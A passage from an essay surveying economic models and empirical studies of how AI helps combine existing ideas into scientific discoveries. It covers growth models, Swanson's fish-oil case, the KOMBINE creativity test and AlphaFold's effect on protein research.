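Raising θ from 0 to 0.2 roughly doubles discoveries in the middle column but multiplies them by 3.6 in the last one, so better prediction helps more when people have more ideas to combine. For the same reason, better prediction makes teamwork more valuable. Two researchers who pool ten different ideas each will discover 50% more than they would apart if θ is 0.1, but no more if θ is 0.

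In this model, however, better prediction does not change the long-run growth rate. Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls back towards zero as ideas accumulate, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any search method. Growth then settles at λ*n*/(1 − φ), where *n* is the population growth rate. With λ at 0.5 and *n* at 1%, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 would permanently raise growth from 1% to 1.25% a year, while raising θ would speed up growth only temporarily. But if θ stayed at any fixed value above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit.

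The model has no measure of distance, so it makes AI equally good at finding ordinary and unusual combinations. Drug companies' screening records could be used to test this by comparing success rates for compounds that resemble the training data and compounds that don't. The records could also be used to test the decline of θ. If companies kept the same prediction method while their libraries grew from a million compounds to a billion, the records would show whether the number of successful compounds kept rising. Neither test would measure θ directly, because θ is not the accuracy of any actual AI system.

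### Ranked queues of costly tests

In the 2018 model, testing has no separate cost. In two later papers (2023 and 2024), the same economists have AI rank candidates, such as molecules or materials, before anyone pays to test them. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), these papers show that better ranking can reduce the cost and length of a search.

Suppose a company has 100 candidate materials (all numbers here are invented). Each has an independent 2% chance of working, a test costs $1 million, and a success is worth $30 million. A test brings in $600,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so the company tests nothing.

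Now suppose an AI model identifies ten candidates with an 11% chance each and gives the other ninety a 1% chance each. The average is still 2%, but testing one of the top ten is now worth $3.3 million. The company tests these ten in turn until one works. It has a 69% chance of success and runs 6.3 tests on average. It never tests the other ninety, since each test would be worth only $300,000.

The ranking can still place good distant candidates too low. Suppose that ten of the ninety are unlike anything in the training data and really have a 5% chance, while the other eighty have a 0.5% chance. The average for the ninety is still 1%, so the model's predictions look accurate for the group. But a test of one of the distant ten is worth $1.5 million, and the company never runs it, so it never gets the data that would correct the model. If a test cost only $100,000, every candidate would be worth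 testing.

Testing candidates in ranked order therefore leads to distant discoveries only if the ranking is about as accurate for unfamiliar candidates as for familiar ones, or if tests are cheap. A company could check the ranking by testing a random sample of the candidates its model rates poorly, then comparing predictions with results separately for candidates at different distances from the training data. Records of ordinary searches aren't enough for this check, because they mostly cover candidates that somebody already considered promising.

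Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into stages and argue that AI helps some stages and fields more than others. It offers more in biology, which has a lot of data, than in physics, where anomalies are rare. Its effect is also clearer in design than in generating questions. In design, scientists use tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

### Answers along a random path

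Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, model how far researchers should venture from what they know. Their model doesn't include AI, but later models that do are based on it. It represents each question in a field as a point on a line and its answer as a number. The answers follow a Brownian path, which is continuous and moves up and down at random. Similar questions therefore tend to have similar answers, and people are less certain of a question's answer the further it is from a question they have already answered.

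If a question is a distance *d* beyond the last known answer, the variance of the best guess (its expected squared error) is *d*. If the question lies in a gap of length *X* between two known answers, at distance *d* from one of them, the variance is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. For example, the variance is 2 for a question 2 units beyond the last known answer, but 1 for a question in the middle of a 4-unit gap.

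People use these guesses to make decisions. A perfect answer to a question is worth 1, and a guess is worth 1 − (squared error)/*q*, where *q* measures how much error people can tolerate. If the variance of a guess is above *q*, they do better to leave things as they are, which is worth 0. A discovery at a distance *d* beyond the frontier also improves guesses about the questions in between, and for distances up to 4*q* its total value is *d* − *d*²/(6*q*).

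| Distance beyond the frontier (*q* = 1) | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.15 |

The best distance is 3*q*. A nearer discovery improves guesses about too few questions, and a more distant one leaves people too uncertain about the questions in between. Finding an answer takes more effort when the initial guess is less certain, so researchers who consider only the immediate benefit choose a distance between 2*q* and 3*q*.

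Carnehl and Schneider find that a patient funder may still want "moonshots", meaning discoveries beyond the distance with the highest immediate value. In the table, a discovery at 6 followed by one at 3 leaves the same knowledge as a discovery at 3 followed by one at 6. But after the moonshot, the second researcher has a known answer on each side, so the variance is 1.5 instead of 3, and success is more likely. The moonshot is harder to achieve, so the funder gains only if research costs are neither very low nor very high. Even paying all of those costs won't persuade researchers to attempt moonshots, so the funder also has to reward success.

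All these results assume that uncertainty grows steadily with distance, so no theory can make a distant answer more certain than a nearby one, as Einstein's roughly did for gravitational waves. The line also contains every question from the start, so it cannot represent a discovery like X-rays, which raised questions nobody had thought to ask. Carnehl and Schneider say the line represents one mature discipline, and they separately discuss discoveries that open new fields.

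Researchers could test the assumption on protein structures, Carnehl and Schneider's main illustration. The Protein Data Bank holds more than 150,000 experimentally determined structures. Researchers could predict each one using only those known before it, then compare the error with the distance between the protein's amino-acid sequence and the closest sequence whose structure was already known. If the model is right, the squared error should double when the distance doubles, at least for proteins beyond the known range. If it grows more slowly, distant predictions are more useful than the model implies.

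### AI that works between known points

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) adds AI to this framework. Gans assumes that AI perfectly answers any question between two known points if the points are at most a distance *R* apart. AI adds nothing when the points are further apart or when the question lies beyond the outermost known point. For example, if doctors know a drug's effects at 10 mg and 50 mg, AI may predict its effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg.

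In this model, human scientists make all the distant discoveries, and AI can only change how far beyond the frontier they choose to go. If a discovery is at a distance *d* of no more than *R* from the frontier, AI can answer every question in between perfectly, so the discovery is worth *d*. A discovery further away than *R* has the same value as it would without AI. The results are simplest when research costs almost nothing.

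| AI's range *R* (*q* = 1) | Distance scientists choose | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

When *R* is below 1.5*q*, scientists ignore the AI. When it is between 1.5*q* and 3*q*, they choose a less distant question than they would without AI, so that the AI can cover the whole gap. When it is above 3*q*, they choose a more distant one. A moderately capable AI therefore makes research less novel but more valuable, at least in the short run.

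Gans also claims that the middle range, where AI reduces novelty, disappears when research is expensive enough, but his payoff formulas seem to imply otherwise. If AI's range falls just short of the distance a scientist would have chosen anyway, choosing a slightly nearer question lets AI answer every question in the gap perfectly, however expensive the research is. When research is very expensive, the middle range runs from about 0.9*q* to 2*q* under these formulas. The loss of novelty may therefore be more common than he suggests.

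AI also makes it more valuable to fill some existing gaps. Suppose AI can predict results across gaps of up to 25 mg. It cannot cover the gap between 10 mg and 50 mg, but an experiment at 30 mg splits that gap into two of 20 mg, and AI can cover both. Another version of the paper includes AI that scientists use themselves. Gans finds that this kind of AI lowers the cost of work in established areas, which encourages scientists to fill gaps between known results.

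Gans (2025), in *Growth in AI Knowledge*, extends the idea to a whole economy and lets AI vary in accuracy as well as in the width of the gaps it can cover. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise it, modest AI again favours incremental research, and only more capable AI encourages novelty. But greater novelty leaves existing knowledge less dense, which can slow growth even though AI makes research more productive in the model.

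The results of both papers depend heavily on the assumption that AI can only interpolate. Gans plausibly argues that a gradual loss of accuracy would not change his main results, but AI that could extrapolate reliably would. The meaning of "between" is also much clearer on a line than in real data, where almost every new example counts as extrapolation by Balestriero and colleagues' definition.

Researchers could test the assumption by measuring how an AI model's error changes with the distance between known points, and how much it rises beyond the outermost point. Gans's theory also predicts that after a tool comes into wide use, new experiments should cluster at the greatest distance from earlier results at which the tool still works. Testing this would require scientists to choose a measure of distance before looking at the results.

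### Competition between firms with the same tools

Bazzichi and colleagues assume instead that AI makes it easier to combine ideas at any distance and helps most with distant ones. In their simulation, the rate at which a firm succeeds is proportional to e^(−*d*/(1 + 2α)), where *d* is the distance between the ideas and α is the share of research tasks that AI performs. Raising α from 0 to 0.8 increases this rate by 85% at a distance of 1 and by about 240% at a distance of 2.

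Firms may not respond by attempting more distant combinations, even though these bring larger improvements, because a successful firm earns profits only until a rival replaces its product, and AI helps rivals too. For example, a product might earn $10 million a year for a firm that discounts future profits at 5% a year. If the yearly rate of replacement is also 5%, the product is worth $10 million/(0.05 + 0.05), or $100 million. If the replacement rate rises to 20%, the value falls to $40 million.

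Faster replacement reduces the value of both nearby and distant combinations, so it doesn't by itself make firms prefer nearby ones. But Bazzichi and colleagues assume that a distant success opens up more opportunities for later research. These opportunities attract more rivals, so the firm that made the distant discovery loses its position sooner. AI makes this disadvantage more important by speeding up innovation in general, which shifts firms' preference toward nearby combinations.

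In their main simulation, firms choose increasingly distant combinations until AI performs about 80% of research tasks, then move back towards nearer ones. The growth rate of knowledge rises throughout, because discoveries become more frequent. In another simulation, distant discoveries are more valuable but also open up more opportunities, and new firms enter more easily. The distance firms choose peaks when AI performs about 25% of tasks, and the growth rate of knowledge peaks at about 70%. These percentages depend on parameters that the economists chose rather than estimated, so they aren't forecasts.

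This result depends on the assumption that the number of new opportunities varies with distance. Without that assumption, more automation would never reduce the distance that firms choose, and would normally increase it. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that firms often choose combinations that are too close together from society's point of view, because firms don't count the benefits of later discoveries by others. They show that this happens whenever a typical innovation increases the stock of knowledge by less than about 172%, if the number of firms and the level of automation stay the same.

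Economists could test the assumption by using patent text or citations to measure the distance between the ideas each invention combines. They would then record how many rivals enter the area after the invention's release and how soon one of them takes over the market. If inventions that combine distant ideas don't lose their markets sooner than those that combine close ones, competition is unlikely to cause the retreat that the model describes. Low market values for patents on distant combinations would not show that these inventions lose their markets sooner, because investors may simply find them harder to judge.

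## How well trained models find valuable combinations

The economists assume in their models that AI systems have some level of skill, but we need experiments and records to find out how much skill the systems actually have. AI can find valuable combinations in existing knowledge only if some remain unnoticed. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found one such combination in 1986.

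### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, small arteries in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, Swanson found a few reports that these patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched for articles on the same blood properties that did not mention Raynaud's in their titles, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Fish oil might therefore help Raynaud's patients. He drew on 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about the blood changes that might relieve Raynaud's. No citations or other bibliographic clues linked the two groups of articles.

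Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he later found others, including one between magnesium and migraine.

In a letter to a journal of information science, Swanson reported that doctors at Albany Medical College had tested fish oil on 32 Raynaud's patients and concluded that it may help them tolerate cold. Patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which (*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, 1989). The treatment has had little testing since. A review of alternative treatments, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), found only three randomised trials of essential fatty acids for Raynaud's.

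The idea was also closer to existing research than the missing citations suggest. *Evening primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon* (1985) had already reported a trial of another oil rich in essential fatty acids. Patients felt better, although objective measures of blood flow did not change.

Swanson's case is good evidence that useful combinations can lie unused in published research, but it doesn't show that a program could have picked this one out. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible partners for Raynaud's by how many topics they shared with it, and fish oil came 1,025th. It came 1,512th when ranked by a statistical measure of the links. Testing each candidate on the first list in a 32-patient trial would take almost 33,000 patients to reach fish oil. A doctor could dismiss most of the list at a glance,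 but the doctor would then be making the selection instead of the program.

### Predicting discoveries from older text

To measure how well a model selects combinations, researchers can train it only on text from before a cut-off date and have it rank combinations that nobody had published by then. They count how many of the top-ranked combinations appeared in later papers and compare that with the number expected from random choices.

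The test fails if the training data includes text written after the discovery. Any current language model has been trained on text about Swanson's work, so its ability to suggest fish oil for Raynaud's isn't evidence that it could find such a combination itself. To avoid this problem, *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* repeated his case using only sentences published before 1986. But in one of its experiments, the program received both "Raynaud's disease" and "fish oil" and only had to find what connected them. This is called *closed* discovery, whereas a real search is *open* discovery, in which the program gets only the starting point.

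Leakage can also come from the researchers. Someone who already knows the answer can keep adjusting a program until it ranks fish oil at the top, and developers have tested their programs on Swanson's few examples for decades.

The first large tests of this kind used fairly simple models. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained one on about three million abstracts, mostly from materials science, and used it to suggest materials that turn heat into electricity. When they trained it only on older abstracts, its top 50 suggestions were about eight times as likely as random untested materials to be studied for this purpose within five years. Mario Krenn and colleagues predicted which pairs of concepts would become linked in quantum physics, and later in AI research. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans (2023) improved such predictions by adding data on which scientists had worked on which topics.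 Their improvement implies that a model can do well on these tests by predicting what scientists will do next rather than which ideas are good.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) broke 16,068 papers on language models down into recurring ideas and trained two separate small models. One scores how plausibly a set of ideas could belong in the same paper, and the other scores how well placed existing authors are to think of it. They use these scores to look for plausible sets that few authors are in a position to propose.

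To test the ranking on later papers, they rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which gave 191 ideas and 1,143,135 possible sets of three. They then compared the 10,000 top-ranked sets with the 2,424 sets that appeared in 2025 papers. The weight in this table is how strongly the ranking favours sets that authors are unlikely to think of.

| Weight | Sets recovered (21.2 expected by chance) | Sets with no precedent (12.3 expected by chance) |
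|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The 762 sets recovered in the first row are 36 times as many as chance would produce, but 733 of them had already appeared in earlier papers. The best result in the table for unprecedented sets is 40, which is about three times chance and only one in 250 of the sets on the list. Artiles and colleagues use a weight of 0.7 to generate new ideas, but at 0.6 the method already recovers only 16 unprecedented sets, close enough to the 12.3 expected by chance to be luck.

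The method's more unusual suggestions may still be good. The test scores an idea by whether anybody published it in 2025, regardless of its quality, so a method that is good at finding what scientists overlook is bound to score poorly in the short run. Artiles and colleagues accept that one year is too short and call their result an early proxy.

Their two models are also tiny compared with a large language model, so the test doesn't show how well a large language model would do if its training had stopped in 2024. They did use a language model to describe the ideas in each paper. If its training data included papers from 2025, its descriptions could reflect a little knowledge from after 2024, though probably not much, since it was summarising papers it had been given.

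### Connecting a whale to a mattress

Asking for connections that probably nobody has made can avoid the problem of dates. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) does this with a test called KOMBINE, which gives a model random pairs of things with no known relationship. The latest version covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and 75 people.

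| Task | Example of an answer | Valid answers from models | Valid answers from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association: link the pair by a chain of facts | Radio leads to the Milky Way through a song about Van Gogh and his painting *The Starry Night* | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy: find matching relationships and use them to invent something | A mattress hosts dust mites and a whale hosts barnacles, so the vacuum cleaner suggests a whale-grooming drone | 53.4% | 32.9% |
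| Blending: find an abstract description that fits both, then invent a mixture | Adam Smith and bacteria share the theme of order without central control, which leads to a "market colony" | 43.4% | 12.8% |

Other AI models judge whether each answer is valid, for example by checking every fact in a chain. A valid answer earns points for surprise, based on the distance in meaning between the things it connects, and for originality, based on how much it differs from other answers to the same question. An invalid answer gets zero for everything.

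Blending is the hardest task for models, mainly because they struggle to describe what the two things have in common. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate structure with air pockets made by living gas exchange, which fits bread but not photosynthesis. When models did find a valid description, they invented a coherent mixture 97.1% of the time. At least one model succeeded with each pair. The order of difficulty varies by model, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better at blending (64.8%) than at analogy (55.4%).

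The people scored below nearly every model on each task. But they were adults recruited online, and Schapiro and colleagues note that scientists or artists might do better. Any question a person skipped counted as zero, and linking things by a chain of facts favours those who remember many facts. Even when all three AI judges of analogies and blends agreed, they matched human judgments only 75% of the time.

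KOMBINE tests the ability to propose combinations. A whale-grooming drone is a valid analogy, but its score doesn't measure whether the drone is worth building.

### Returning to familiar ideas

Different models also tend to propose similar inventions. In KOMBINE, 412 of the 2,070 inventions shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair. This happened with 37.3% of blends but only 2.6% of analogies. Schapiro and colleagues call these "inventive multiples", after the discoveries that several scientists make independently. But the models are not independent. Those from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to match as those from different companies, which suggests that some of the overlap comes from how companies train their models rather than from the pair.

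Artiles and colleagues found similar repetition within a single model. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 a catalogue of 273 ideas and asked it 300 separate times for a new, feasible combination of three of them. They calculated the effective number of distinct proposals, which would be 300 if no two proposals shared an idea and 1 if all were identical.

| Source of the 300 combinations | Effective number of distinct proposals |
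|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, asked separately each time | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, all in one session | 197.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked separately each time | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all in one session | 182.7 |
| The method of Artiles and colleagues | 225.2 |
| Random choice | 250.4 |

Much of the repetition therefore comes from asking a model the same question from scratch each time. The model avoids most of this repetition when it can see its earlier answers.

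Choosing at random easily produces variety, so the quality of the ideas matters too. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote up ten combinations from each source as short proposals, and people with postgraduate degrees rated them. The new method and Claude's own choices tied with an average rating of 4.03, ahead of random choice at 3.75 and Gemini at 3.68. With so few ratings, the order of the last two could easily be luck. But random combinations scored surprisingly close to the rest, which suggests that a fluent write-up can make almost any combination look promising.

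An automated system then ran small experiments on all 40 ideas and wrote reports, which another AI model compared. This time the random combinations came clearly last. On a scale where higher is better, their average rank was 0.295, compared with 0.633 for the new method, 0.574 for Claude and 0.495 for Gemini. Even rough experiments separated good combinations from bad ones better than reading the proposals did.

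The experiments also brought back the familiar ideas. Only two of Claude's ten proposals were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but eight of the ten final reports were. (Two of the researchers founded a company that sells tools for finding research ideas, and it funded the study.)

### Patel's question

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery, even though they had memorised a large part of human knowledge. Patel thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice when scattered facts about a symptom pointed to a cure. Swanson had done roughly that with a database of medical articles.

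In his essay *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the writer Gwern Branwen proposed a way for language models to search for valuable combinations. People's minds keep working in the background, and insights come to them unasked, whereas a language model does nothing between questions and does not learn from its answers. Gwern suggested having a program repeatedly pick two concepts from memory. One model would look for a connection that isn't obvious, a second would judge whether it was worth keeping, and the good ones would go back into memory for further combination. He expected this to be expensive because most pairs lead nowhere, and he called the cost a "daydreaming tax".

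Gwern's loop closely resembles Weitzman's growth model, in which researchers test pairs of ideas and add the successful combinations to the stock of ideas. The loop depends heavily on the model that judges the pairs, because good pairs are so rare that even a fairly accurate judge would approve mostly bad ones.

KOMBINE suggests that current models can do the first half of the loop fairly well. The second half is harder. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song et al., 2026) argues that neither the probability a language model gives a design nor the model's own assessment of it reliably predicts how the design will perform, especially when the design is unlike existing ones. Its system therefore combines the language model with a statistical model that learns from each test result and estimates both the value of untried designs and how uncertain that estimate is. On an antibody-design task, the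 combined system found designs with 18.2% lower binding energy (lower is better) after 200 tests than a language model that only reflected on its own results. On a small-molecule task, it scored more than 60% higher than either a language model or a standard statistical search alone.

These results support Gwern's view that generating ideas and judging them are separate jobs. But Yu and colleagues' system judged ideas by test results, with a fixed measure of success for each task. Someone connecting random concepts doesn't know in advance what success would look like.

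By 2026, Patel's question as he had put it no longer fitted the facts. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) even argues that AI is already a significant participant in discovery and that the scientist's role can shrink largely to setting a goal, prompting the system and supervising it. One system he lists is Robin, in which several AI agents read papers, propose hypotheses and analyse data. FutureHouse, the research organisation that developed it, reported that Robin had suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, and that the drug had the intended effect on cells in the laboratory. This is the kind of medical connection Patel had in mind, and it is a clear recombination, since both the drug and the disease were well known. People still had to run the laboratory experiments, and a good result in cells does not show that the drug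 works in patients.

When an AI system takes part in a discovery, it can be hard to tell what it contributed. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, the group may have supplied part of the answer. This is the same problem as leakage in a test on later discoveries, except that the information would have reached the model through a conversation instead of its training data. To work out how much credit Claude deserves, someone would need a full record of what it had been told and, ideally, a test of what it suggests without that information.

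### Research after scientists adopt AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how AI changes what scientists work on, which tests and single discoveries don't show. They examined 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify those that relied on AI, mostly older machine-learning methods rather than large language models. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

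AI may not have caused all of this difference. Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published a paper that used AI, and people who publish more have more chances to be counted. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 63% chance of being counted as a user, and one with 10 papers would have about a 10% chance. Hao and colleagues also found the advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which removes some of the doubt, but they say they cannot fully establish the cause.

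They also measured the range of topics by placing each paper at a point in an abstract space according to its content and calculating how much of the space a batch of papers covers. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They think this is most likely because AI draws scientists to subjects with plenty of data.

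The 4.63% is the difference between papers that used AI and papers that didn't. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so the figure doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Some of the gap may also come from wording, because papers that all mention neural networks will look more alike even if their subjects differ.

Protein research moved in the opposite direction, towards proteins that had no experimental structure. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2. Scientists had by then worked out about 130,000 different structures by experiment, often at a cost of $100,000 or more each. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which the predictions added little, with proteins that had none. Basic research on the proteins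 without a structure rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by more towards the end of the period. The comparison assumes that research on the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AlphaFold. Some of this relative increase could be attention that moved away from the other proteins.

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) draws on 245,396 experimental structures. The study of novel proteins had long been in decline, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold2's release.

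The two sets of findings are compatible. If AI draws scientists to subjects with plenty of data, a tool that supplies data on neglected subjects should draw them to those subjects. AlphaFold2 gave biologists usable structures for thousands of little-studied proteins, whereas most of the tools in Hao and colleagues' study work best where scientists have already collected a lot of data.

AlphaFold2 did not replace experiments either. Hill and Stein found that biologists kept publishing experimental structures at almost the same rate and used the predictions as starting points for new experimental structures. Habit may be part of the reason, since many established scientists prefer the work they trained for. Hill and Stein also found little sign that biologists had moved towards proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly, although they cite a 2026 study by Qian that found scientists turning away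 from the well-predicted ones.

So far the new basic research has not led to more early work on drugs. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules act on each protein. They found no increase in the three years after the release for proteins that had lacked a structure, though the figures are noisy and companies often keep such tests private. Studies that Bazzichi and colleagues review found that where AI has sped up drug discovery, it has helped most with drugs of medium novelty and in firms whose in-house experts know enough to discard its false positives.
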